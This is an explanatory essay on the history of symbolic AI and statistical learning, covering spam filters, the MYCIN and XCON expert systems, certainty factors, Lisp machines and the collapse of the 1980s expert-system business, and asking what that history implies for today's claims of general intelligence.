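# Symbolic AI, statistical learning, and what the shift between them says about claims of general intelligence

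## Rules written by hand and patterns learned from data

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do. From the late 1950s through the 1980s, most researchers wrote down facts and rules and programmed computers to reason with them. During the 1990s, the field moved towards programs that adjust their own settings using large collections of examples, and today's chatbots developed from that work.

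Symbolic AI and statistical learning have each been the leading approach to AI, and under each, prominent people forecast machines that could do whatever people do. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations". By 1985 they were nowhere near that. The computing historian Thomas Haigh quotes the forecast in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column in Communications of the ACM. In a later column, *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, he pairs it with a 2024 forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expected superhuman general-purpose intelligence within four or five years.

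An earlier leading kind of AI was also said to be close to general intelligence, and it failed to get there. That failure could be strong evidence against the same claim about the current leading kind, or it could tell us only about a different technology that was also called AI. How much weight to give it depends a good deal on how alike the two technologies are.

### What the terms mean

Symbolic AI builds intelligent programs from symbols, rules and logic that people write down. A symbol is a token that stands for something, such as "penguin" or "bird", and a rule might be that every penguin is a bird. The program chains rules together to reach conclusions that nobody typed in. Most early AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a programming language that John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, designed in the late 1950s for handling lists of symbols.

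In statistical learning, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers, and people fit those numbers to data instead of writing the model's behaviour by hand. A neural network is a learned model made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. The best-known early one was the Mark I Perceptron, a machine that Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s to recognise images. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes its 400-pixel camera, which fed 512 adjustable weights that drove eight outputs. Training strengthened or weakened the weights until the outputs fitted the sample pictures. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, usually with further training to make it useful.

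A paradigm is the set of methods, problems and standards of success that a research community shares at a given time. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, describes two paradigms for AI. In the "logic-inspired" one, people design both the symbols and the rules of inference. In the "brain-inspired" one, people design only the procedure for changing connection strengths, and the network learns the rest from data. All three researchers made their names with neural networks, and their division leaves out a large middle ground of statistical methods that don't use them.

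Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of a machine to do most intellectual work that people can do. Definitions vary, and a forecast is only as clear as the definition it uses. Simon wrote about jobs in organisations. The proposal for the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name was based on a broader conjecture, that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

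### One small task, done both ways

Spam filtering shows the difference between hand-written rules and learned patterns well, because people have built filters both ways and compared them. The task doesn't require general intelligence.

The obvious way to filter spam is to write rules by hand. Microsoft's Outlook 2000 mail program came with 58 patterns, one of which looked for messages whose body contained ",000", "!!" and "$" together. Rules like this work quite well at first. The programmer Paul Graham found that the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam while wrongly flagging 1.2% of his legitimate mail. He spent about six months on such rules before trying anything else (Graham, 2002, *A Plan for Spam*). The last few percent of spam proved very hard to catch, and each time he made the rules stricter, they blocked more legitimate mail. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*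 (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) had already noted that spam changes, so someone has to keep retuning the rules, and that a rule usually gives a yes or no without a degree of confidence.

The other way is to count words. Graham took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and had a program count how often each word occurred in each pile. A word's spam probability is its rate in the spam divided by the sum of its rates in the two piles. He doubled the counts from legitimate mail so that the filter would be more likely to let messages through, and kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99.

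Suppose a word occurs 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail. Its rate in spam is 200/4,000, or 0.05, and its doubled rate in legitimate mail is 20/4,000, or 0.005. The spam probability is then 0.05/0.055, about 0.91.

When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose spam probabilities are furthest from 0.5. It multiplies those probabilities together to get A, multiplies together one minus each probability to get B, and estimates the chance that the message is spam as A/(A + B). It discards any message that scores above 0.9. In Graham's mail, "sex" had a probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, so a message with both words and no other evidence gets a spam probability of 99.97%.

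The arithmetic treats each word as a separate piece of evidence, which is plainly false, since some words tend to turn up together. The method works anyway. Graham reported missing fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 with no legitimate mail lost, though that was one man's mailbox. The counts also turned up things he had not thought of. The code "ff0000", which makes text bright red on a web page, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word. "Lisp" acted almost as a password, because his friends used the word and spammers never did. (He printed the formulas as Lisp code, a reminder that the language and symbolic AI are separate things.)

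Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, tested both kinds of filter on the same mail: 481 spam messages and 618 legitimate ones that one of the researchers had received. They trained a word-count filter on nine tenths of the messages and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been tested. Outlook's 58 patterns caught 53% of the spam, while the word-count filter caught 84% using 50 words. With both filters, about one blocked message in twenty was legitimate. The patterns were also fragile, catching only 39% in their original, case-sensitive form.

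The comparison slightly favours the learned filter, because it was trained on this one person's mail, while Microsoft wrote the rules for everybody. But much of the purpose of learning is to adapt easily to one person's mail, and the learned filter still did better when the researchers gave it very little training data. Neither filter was accurate enough to delete mail without the user seeing it. The researchers found that if losing a legitimate message is 999 times as bad as letting a spam message through, a user is better off with no filter.

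Human knowledge was still useful in systems that learned from data. Sahami and colleagues built a filter from words alone that caught 94.3% of the junk mail in a small test of 251 messages. They then added about 35 phrases and 20 other clues that they had picked by hand, such as whether the sender's address ended in ".edu". Most of the 20 came from one short brainstorming meeting. The filter learned from data how much weight to give each clue. With these additions, it caught 98.3% of the junk and no longer blocked any legitimate mail.

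A person can still read Graham's filter because every number in it belongs to a word. Neural networks can't be read this way because their knowledge is spread across the connection weights, with no known match between a given weight and a given fact. Unlike a symbolic program, an LLM has no list of the rules behind its answer.

### From Dartmouth to 2026

Most of the dates in this chronology come from Haigh's columns and from the logician Jeremy Avigad's *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025), which covers the history from the symbolic side.

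- 1956: A summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. About twenty people came, most of them for short stays, and neural networks were on the agenda alongside logic.
- 1969: Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing how few patterns a network with a single layer of weights can recognise.
- Early 1980s: Companies and governments put large sums into expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem.
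- 1986: Attendance at AI conferences peaked. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a way to train networks with several layers.
- Late 1980s: The expert-system business collapsed and an AI winter began, meaning a period of sharply reduced money and interest.
- 1988: Judea Pearl published *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*.
- 1997: IBM's Deep Blue, a symbolic system, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov.
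- 2012: AlexNet, a neural network from Hinton's group in Toronto, easily won the leading image-recognition contest.
- 2017: Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind LLMs.
- 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- 2026: LLMs dominated AI research. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, counted 264 papers with LLMs in their titles at one large AI conference in 2025, against a single paper in 2022.

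Writers disagree about whether there was an earlier AI winter in the 1970s. Senator dates one from the middle of the decade to 1980. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, argues that it didn't happen, citing the growth in membership of the main American computing society's AI group from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, however, and Haigh accepts that the few laboratories that depended on big military contracts may well have suffered.

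### Two mistakes about the 1990s

Symbolic AI declined in the 1990s, though people often remember that decade as its heyday. Conference attendance fell from 1986 until about 1999. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh uses Google's count of phrases in printed English to show that "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s, and that both then dropped steeply. By 2010, mentions of AI had fallen to less than a third of their peak. Phrase counts are a crude measure, and they miss places such as South Korea, where AI publications and funding rose through the early 1990s. Teaching also changed more slowly, which may be one reason people misplace the peak. Haigh studied AI at Manchester in those years and still learned mostly symbolic methods.

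Symbolic AI lost its investors and much of its standing in the late 1980s, after it had fallen short of its own promises but before learning systems had beaten it at most of its tasks.

Neural networks did not drive AI's turn to probability. Pearl's work, which did much to make probability respectable in AI, used Bayesian networks, diagrams that link beliefs to observations and update the odds as evidence comes in. Pearl's idea was that human experts would draw the links, so this was still partly knowledge written by hand. A group at IBM, working on speech recognition since the 1970s, used a large body of text to estimate how likely one word is to follow another. By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream research on parsing sentences. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 book, which became the standard AI textbook, gave special attention to probability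 and had one chapter out of 27 on neural networks. The spam filters of 1998 to 2002, part of the same movement, learned from data without neural networks.

Neural networks were part of AI from its founding, and Rosenblatt was at first as prominent as Simon or Minsky. The networks lost their place in computer science after Minsky and Papert's book, and by the 1980s the main AI textbooks had dropped them. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich wrote two sentences on learning programs that start from random networks, reporting that "none of them have met with any degree of success".

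Work continued in engineering and psychology departments, under names such as pattern recognition and machine learning. Its successes included a Bell Labs network that commercial check-reading machines used from 1996 to recognise handwritten digits. Even so, according to Haigh's account in Communications of the ACM, neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference tried to recruit machine-learning specialists to its programme committee, but few accepted. Many of them did not think of their work as AI, and the label still carried a stigma from the AI winter.

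In *Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture on the history of the term, Haigh says that the name covered only symbolic work from the 1970s to the 1990s and flipped to statistical learning within the last decade or so. Forecasts about "AI" from 1985 and 2025 therefore concern different technologies, developed by largely separate communities. This weakens the bare argument that AI has failed before, but doesn't refute it, since Simon's error was to extrapolate from impressive early results, which people can do with any method. Rich's verdict is a different kind of caution, because it shows an expert, at the height of symbolic AI, confidently dismissing the approach that now leads the field.

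People draw three conclusions from this history. Some think the present boom repeats that of the 1980s, and Senator takes the fate of expert systems as a warning for LLMs, though he does not rule out that LLMs will live up to expectations. Others think that learning and computing power win. Hinton expressed a similar view in an interview with Communications of the ACM, where he denied that neural networks are a bubble and said that they improve automatically with more data and faster computers. Still others expect the field to change its methods again before it reaches general intelligence, as Yann LeCun suggested in the same interview: "We need new paradigms."

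## How expert systems worked and what they achieved

How useful the 1980s boom is as a guide to the present one depends partly on how well expert systems worked. Some did their jobs very well.

An expert system has two parts. The knowledge base holds rules and facts about a subject, such as infectious disease, and the inference engine is a general program that draws conclusions from them. Conventional programs of the time usually mixed the two, so changing the medical knowledge meant changing the code. Keeping them apart also let builders reuse the engine. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give. Allen Newell, in his foreword to a book about the project, called it the "granddaddy of expert systems". MYCIN's builders later removed the medical rules and kept the rest as a shell, EMYCIN, which other people could fill with rules from other fields.

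Each rule, also called a production rule, pairs some conditions with a conclusion. One of MYCIN's rules is that if a bacterium is rod-shaped, grows in air and gives a negative result on the Gram stain (a standard laboratory test), there is strong evidence that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. MYCIN started with 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978. Nobody had to link them together. According to *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976), the program filed each new rule under the item its conclusion was about, and could use it from then on.

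### MYCIN: from the question back to the facts

MYCIN worked by backward chaining, which starts from the question and works back to the facts that would settle it. A consultation began like this:

1. Rule 92, the top rule, recommends drugs if the patient has an organism that needs treatment. The engine has no value for that condition, so it looks for rules that could supply one.
2. It finds rule 90, under which an organism needs treatment if it is linked to significant disease. It has no value for that either, so it looks again.
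3. Five rules bear on whether an organism is significant. Under rule 38, it probably is if it came from a normally sterile part of the body.
4. To apply rule 38, the engine needs to know where the sample came from. No rule supplies this, so the program prints a question for the doctor.

The engine then applies the answers back up the chain of rules. If an answer makes one condition of a rule false, the engine drops the rule without checking its remaining conditions, which spares the doctor some irrelevant questions. For laboratory results, the engine asks the doctor first and tries to infer the answer from other rules if the doctor types "unknown". For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tries its rules first and asks only if they are not enough. To avoid circular reasoning, the engine ignores any rule that depends on something it is already trying to find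 out.

*The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) includes parts of a consultation about a 55-year-old man with a blood infection. After about fifty questions, MYCIN had narrowed the cause to four possible bacteria. It recommended gentamicin, a drug that covers all four, with a dose based on his weight. MYCIN chose drugs using Stanford Hospital's laboratory figures on how often each drug worked against each bacterium, and it checked for reasons not to give a drug, such as an allergy.

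### XCON: from the order forward to the machine

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built XCON, which he called R1, for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose from a long list of options, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to check each order, add whatever was missing and work out where the parts would go. DEC had tried and failed several times to write a conventional program for this, as McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981).

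XCON used forward chaining, which starts from the known facts and applies rules until no more rules apply. The customer's order goes into a working memory. On each cycle, the engine finds the rules whose conditions match the memory and applies one of them, which changes the memory, so different rules match on the next cycle. For example, if the order has a disk drive designed to connect to two controllers, and two suitable controllers with nothing attached, one rule assigns the drive to both. When several rules match, the choice between them often doesn't matter. When it does, the engine applies the rule that takes more of the facts into account, since it probably fits the case better.

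A typical order had about 90 components, and XCON applied about 1,000 rules to it in two and a half minutes of computer time. McDermott (1980) reports in *R1* that three rules on average could follow each rule, so a program that had to explore the alternatives would have faced an enormous number of paths. XCON rarely had to explore, because its rules were specific enough to pick a correct next step. The exception was ordering the modules along one of the computer's data channels, where it sometimes tried several sequences.

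The two directions suit different problems. A doctor starts with few facts, and some of the others are slow or expensive to get, so it helps to ask only for those that affect the decision. With a computer order, nearly all the facts are known at the start, but there are far too many possible layouts to test one by one.

McDermott's first prototype of XCON had about 250 rules and took about three person-months to build. For the next five months he showed its output to DEC's experts and rewrote or split the rules behind each mistake. By September 1979 XCON had about 750 rules, and he was surprised that special situations had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. In June 1980 it had 772 rules, of which 480 were about configuring computers and the rest were more general.

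### Adding up uncertain evidence

Many of the rules that specialists supplied for MYCIN were uncertain. Using probability theory would have required far more figures than anyone had, including how common each disease was and how often each combination of symptoms went with it, so the team used certainty factors instead. The expert gave each rule a factor from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true), with 0 meaning no evidence either way.

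The rule about the Enterobacteriaceae has a factor of 0.8. Suppose the evidence gives 1.0 for the stain, 0.8 for the shape and 0.6 for growth in air. The engine takes the lowest value, 0.6, as its confidence in the conditions and multiplies it by the rule's factor of 0.8 to get 0.48 for the conclusion.

If two rules support the same conclusion with factors X and Y, the combined factor is X + Y(1 − X). With 0.7 and 0.6, that is 0.7 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.88. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.3 below certainty, and the second closes 60% of it. The order of the rules does not change the result.

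The early program subtracted the total evidence against a conclusion from the total for it, so one opposing rule at 0.8 could nearly cancel eight or nine rules in favour. To fix this, from about 1977 the engine also divided the result by one minus the smaller total, which turned 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199 into 0.199/0.2, or more than 0.99. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by members of the project, describes the change.

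The formula leaves out how likely the conclusion was to begin with, so the 0.88 is not a probability of 88%. David Heckerman showed in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formula for combining them. In a later article, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, he explains that the formula makes sense if a factor measures how far the evidence shifts the odds. A factor of 0.88 then multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8.3. This would raise a conclusion that started at 50% to 89%, one that started at 10% to 48%, and one that started at 1% to 8%.

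Ranking diseases by their certainty factors can put them in the wrong order. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, gives an example in which the evidence raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The original definition of a certainty factor divides the increase in probability by the largest possible increase. The first disease gets 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and the second gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, although the first is still more likely.

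The formula also treats every rule as independent evidence. Heckerman's example is a set of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands died in the Chernobyl nuclear accident. If each report had a factor of 0.6, the three would combine to 0.94, even if all had copied a single source. Weak evidence accumulates in the same way, so ten rules at 0.2 each combine to 0.89.

Chains of rules can even push belief in the wrong direction. Suppose one rule infers a burglary from a burglar alarm, and another infers the alarm from an earthquake, which can set it off. If the alarm goes off and the radio then reports an earthquake, the chain raises belief in a burglary, when the report should lower it by giving an innocent explanation for the alarm. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against burglary doesn't help, because it would also apply when no alarm had gone off. Heckerman concluded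 that the rules would have to cover every combination of observations, a problem that Bayesian networks avoid.

MYCIN worked well enough despite these problems. Adams attributed this to its short chains of reasoning and simple hypotheses. It also didn't have to find the single best diagnosis, since a drug could cover several candidates at once. The team knew about the problem, and in January 1976 Shortliffe wrote a memo outlining five alternative schemes, one of which would have required the starting probabilities. The team adopted none of them, partly for lack of time but mostly because the program was already doing well.

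### What Lisp offered

MYCIN's builders wrote it in Lisp, where programs and data both take the form of lists. A rule could therefore be both code to run and data to examine. MYCIN ran its rules to reach conclusions, but it could also translate them into English, find those relevant to a given question, and discard any with a condition already known to be false. Some rules determined which other rules to try first.

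Lisp also suited the way people built these systems. A programmer could change one function and try it immediately without rebuilding the whole program, which was useful when every session with an expert produced corrections. Symbolic programs also constantly create lists and then stop using them, and Lisp automatically reclaimed the memory for reuse, a process known as garbage collection.

These conveniences strained the computers of the 1970s. As a program runs, Lisp checks whether a value is a number, a list or something else, and on ordinary hardware these checks could make a simple addition take five times as long. AI programs were also outgrowing the memory that the most common research computer could address, and researchers usually had to share that computer with many other people.

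Lisp machines, workstations with hardware designed to run Lisp, dealt with all of these problems. They checked the type of a value while doing the arithmetic, had circuits to help with garbage collection, and gave one person a whole computer. Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began designing one in 1973, and two companies grew out of that work. An early model from one of them, Symbolics, cost $70,000. That was a lot for a computer used by one person, but it could look reasonable to a firm that hoped to save millions with an expert system and had to pay scarce specialists to build it.

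McDermott ran XCON, the best-known commercial success, on a PDP-10, a large conventional DEC computer, so it did not need a Lisp machine. Its rule language was written in Lisp.

### How well they worked

The best evidence for MYCIN is a blinded trial reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult past cases of meningitis, an infection of the lining of the brain, including bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous cases. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The eight were five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow in the field, a hospital resident and a medical student. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case.

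Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority of judges, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
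| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN's lead over the best of them was two ratings out of 80, far too small to show that it was better, but the trial is good evidence that it performed at about their level. It also used drugs sparingly. Both MYCIN and the doctors who treated the patients covered every treatable cause, but in six cases the doctors gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

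The top score was only 65%, largely because the judges disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, and the other four rated that choice unacceptable.

Ten cases is a small sample, though Yu and colleagues also mention several hundred other test cases that supported the program's competence. The trial also covered only part of a doctor's work. Someone else had already examined the patients and written up the findings, and the judges rated written prescriptions, not their effect on patients. It was still unclear whether doctors would accept such a program and who would be legally responsible for its advice.

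XCON was tested less rigorously but used far more. In October and November 1979, DEC gave it the 50 most recent orders, and six experts checked the results, spending eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes. All but two involved details finer than the human configurers normally worked out, and once McDermott and a DEC engineer had fixed the causes, XCON got those orders right. The experts knew they were checking a program, and nobody tested human configurers on the same orders, so the test does not directly compare XCON with people. DEC was satisfied enough with the results to start using XCON in January 1980. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95–98%, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a Middlesex University teaching page.

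The savings are harder to establish. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that DEC claimed more than $40 million a year for XCON and a related system together. The Middlesex page gives $25 million for XCON, and the other system may account for the difference. Neither source explains how the savings were calculated, or whether they are net of the cost of keeping the rules up to date. DEC went on using XCON for years, which is better evidence of its value than either figure.

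### The case for a few hundred rules

Early AI researchers had looked for powerful general methods of reasoning. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford laboratory that produced MYCIN, concluded from systems like it that expertise comes from knowledge, and that a few hundred carefully chosen rules are enough to match the decisions of a highly capable professional. Haigh reports that Feigenbaum still holds this view.

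MYCIN's results support him, because its reasoning method was simple and its strength came from its rules. Yu and colleagues point out that a program checks every disease in its rules each time, so it can catch a rare one that a doctor might not think of. A program can also be copied, so its use isn't limited by an expert's time.

The other main argument was that people could inspect the reasoning. When MYCIN asked the doctor a question, the doctor could type WHY, and the program would print the rule it was trying to apply. In one of van Melle's examples, MYCIN asked whether the laboratory had added a certain enzyme to a blood sample, which would help to decide whether the organism in the sample was just contamination. Typing WHY again gave the purpose of that step, which was to find out whether the organism was causing significant disease. A third WHY led to rule 90 and the decision whether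 to treat. The doctor could also ask why MYCIN had ruled out a particular organism and learn which condition of which rule had failed.

These explanations were faithful because the program printed the rules it had used. A doctor who disagreed could find the rule responsible and ask for a correction, as DEC's experts did with XCON. But the rules did not include the reasons behind their numbers. One rule for burn patients gave extra weight to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. The rule's certainty factor combined how likely the infection was with how dangerous it would be to miss, and a doctor reading the rule could not tell the two apart.

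Whether a few hundred rules are enough also depends on the size of the problem, and McDermott thought he had been lucky with his. He and DEC had almost started with a bigger one, configuring the company's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints on how they fitted together. He thought that if they had started there, DEC would probably never have adopted XCON.

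## Why the expert-system and Lisp-machine business collapsed

After XCON, many companies believed they could package their own specialists' knowledge in the same way. Senator puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion a year around 1985. IBM, General Motors and other large firms built their own systems, and startups sold tools, advice and special computers to others. Ten years later, most of those startups had failed or moved on to other products. Lisp machines and expert systems had partly different problems.

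### The boom

*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips 1999) follows the companies from their founding. Symbolics, one of the two that grew out of MIT's work on Lisp machines, began in 1980 with $250,000 from friends and family. It soon had fourteen of the MIT laboratory's programmers and money from venture capitalists. The other, Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), tried to pay for its growth out of sales, but by the end of 1983 it had sold only 23 machines, each built by hand, and it then took outside money too. Investors eventually put about $40 million into LMI and more than $70 million into Symbolics. Texas Instruments and Xerox also entered the market. In 1986 the market was worth about $200 million, and Symbolics had 58% of it.

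The best-known software startups were Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group, nicknamed the Gang of Four. They mainly sold shells like EMYCIN, which customers had to fill with their own rules. By 1986 the four had together raised $72 million from investors including Ford, General Motors and DEC. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that Peter Hart, who co-founded another such company, remembered new ventures forming at what seemed like one a week.

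This startup funding totals about $180 million over several years. Even allowing for the smaller startups, large companies and governments must have accounted for most of Senator's figure of $1 billion a year.

Forecasts for the AI market far exceeded sales. Expert-system companies sold about $74 million worth of products in 1985. Forecasts made in 1986 put the whole AI market at $2 billion to $12 billion in 1990, but actual revenue was around $400 million. Phillips warns that reputable magazines printed very different figures for the same year, so all of these numbers are rough. Even so, no plausible error could explain the gap between the forecasts and the revenue.

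### What governments promised and got

Japan's Fifth Generation project, a joint effort by government, industry and universities, began in the early 1980s and aimed to make AI practical by 1992. One goal was a computer that people could use in ordinary language. Feigenbaum, who had co-founded several AI companies, presented the project as a grave threat to American industry and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. The threat never materialised, and the project ended in 1992 having missed its main goals. Phillips summarises later writers, who blamed inflated expectations, the difficulty of setting up a new kind of research institute in Japan, and the researchers' lack of enthusiasm.

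The alarm helped release American government money. In 1983 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began its Strategic Computing Initiative, and by 1993 it had spent over $1 billion on it, according to Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*. The plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), was to give the United States a broad range of machine intelligence technology and demonstrate what that technology could do. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists the three military demonstrations: robotic vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and battle-management software for the Navy.

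DARPA assumed that the existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were basically ready and only needed faster computers. This proved mostly wrong. Work on speech recognition went well, but DARPA gave up the autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, and the pilot's associate did not succeed either. DARPA then quietly redirected its computing research to high-performance numerical machines. However, work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving vehicles.

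Britain answered Japan with the Alvey programme, which combined government and industry money and was partly meant to educate the market. The technology seems to have caught on slowly. A survey in *The use of expert systems in business transformation* found that British organisations made very little use of expert systems, and mostly for routine work.

### The worst case of 1984

Some researchers foresaw trouble. At the main American AI conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described what the worst case might look like in five years. John McDermott, who built XCON, was on the same panel. Drew McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues published the discussion in 1985 as *The Dark Ages of AI*.

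| Drew McDermott's worst case for 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its autonomous vehicles don't work | DARPA dropped the vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to numerical computing. Some of the other research did well. |
| The Fifth Generation project goes nowhere, and Japan's government immediately gets out of computing | The project missed its main goals, but Japan kept it going until 1992. |
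| Every startup fails | LMI filed for bankruptcy in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993. All of the Gang of Four still existed in some form in 1998, though some had new owners or new products. |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all the other large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments stopped selling Lisp machines in 1991. Many large companies cut back on expert systems, but others went on building them. |
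| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Grants became harder to get, but universities kept teaching AI. |
| Researchers hurriedly rename their projects | Many did, and companies renamed their products too. |

Most of the items in McDermott's worst case came true only in part or later than 1989, so Haigh's claim that the disaster took place just as described seems a little strong. But McDermott had said he did not expect the worst case, "nor even a milder version of it", and what followed could fairly be called a milder version.

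Roger Schank, also of Yale, warned the panel that large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people, and that many of the staff had only read a book on the subject. He expected the groups to disappoint and company presidents to complain to the top of the Pentagon. Ron Ohlander of DARPA was calmer, saying that government funding was hard to start but likely to continue once it had started.

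### Why Lisp machines stopped selling

The best figures are in *Symbolics, Inc*, a 1998 MIT student paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, based partly on interviews with the company's founders. Symbolics' product revenue fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988, a drop of 45% in two years. Service revenue doubled to $25.5 million over the same period, far too little to make up the difference.

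Price was the most obvious reason. In 1988 a Symbolics machine cost between $36,000 and $125,000. Sun Microsystems sold general-purpose workstations, starting at $14,000, that ran Lisp well enough for software development.

A specialised computer is worth its price only while it stays well ahead of ordinary ones, and staying ahead means paying for a new design every few years. Symbolics could spread that cost over only 1,000 to 2,000 machines of its main model. Makers of general-purpose chips could spread it over far more customers, and their chips kept getting faster. By the late 1990s an ordinary DEC workstation could emulate a Symbolics computer in software at about the speed of the original chips.

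Symbolics' chief executive, Russell Noftsker, claimed that programmers were ten times as productive on its machines. If that were true, a $100,000 machine could have been a bargain for a well-paid specialist, but there were few such specialists. By 1988 customers worldwide had about 7,000 Lisp machines, and the industry analyst Harvey Newquist thought there might be fewer experienced Lisp programmers than that. Companies that only wanted to run finished expert systems had little use for the best machine for developing them.

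Symbolics also caused some of its own problems. It designed its own monitors and laser printers, put its factory across the country from its engineers, and delivered one generation of machines about a year late and the next about two years late. Customers who wanted only its software, which many admired, had to buy the computer too. In 1986 it signed ten-year leases on offices that it soon didn't need. Graylin and colleagues treat such mismanagement as the main cause of the company's failure.

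That probably gives management too much weight. Texas Instruments, a large, established manufacturer, also left the market. Xerox moved its AI business into a separate company in 1988 and shut it down the next year. Tom Knight, who helped design the original machine, told Phillips that Symbolics had never had better than mediocre management but would probably have struggled even with good managers. LMI is the exception, because its rivals hurt it before Sun could have done much damage. It was losing customers to Symbolics by 1985 and was bankrupt by April 1987.

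Industry insiders could be slow to accept this. In *The Lisp Machine*, a 1991 draft, Withington of Symbolics acknowledged the collapse of many vendors, the move towards standard products and the progress of newer general-purpose processors, but called rumours of the machine's death exaggerated. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy eighteen months later.

DARPA made things worse in the late 1980s when it began to cut its spending on AI research. Many of Symbolics' customers were researchers with military funding, who had less reason than a business to worry about the price. Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program* describes an earlier DARPA scheme to help its AI researchers acquire expensive computers, which had mixed results.

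Graylin and colleagues link part of Symbolics' decline to the end of "Star Wars", President Reagan's missile-defence programme, but Star Wars continued until 1993. Symbolics' product sales had already fallen by 19% in fiscal 1987, before DARPA dropped its vehicle. The cuts probably deepened the slump but are unlikely to have started it.

### Why the expert-system companies struggled

Cheaper workstations should have helped the companies selling shells, since customers no longer needed a $100,000 computer. But many shells were written in Lisp, and this hurt the companies that sold them. The data an expert system needed was usually in the customer's existing databases, and someone had to write software to connect the two. Few corporate programmers knew Lisp, and those who did were expensive. Phillips thinks that companies that started with standard languages or switched early, such as Neuron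 Data, did better than Teknowledge and others that switched late.

The larger problem was that an empty shell left the customer with most of the work. Senator says that the main cost of an expert system was acquiring its knowledge and putting it into a usable form, so businesses wanted products that already contained the knowledge for their industry. The shell companies ended up doing the work as consultants. Carnegie Group earned 90% of its revenue from custom projects in 1986 and still 70% in 1990. Venture capitalists had invested in the hope of selling programs, which cost almost nothing to copy, but consulting revenue grows only as fast as a firm can hire people. Carnegie had not made a profit by 1989.

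An analyst who worked with these companies recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that Teknowledge's standard demonstration of its tool was a wine adviser with about 40 rules. When the analyst suggested building something more serious, the company said it didn't have the resources. If Teknowledge couldn't spare the effort to build a convincing example with its own tool, its customers were unlikely to find building useful systems easy.

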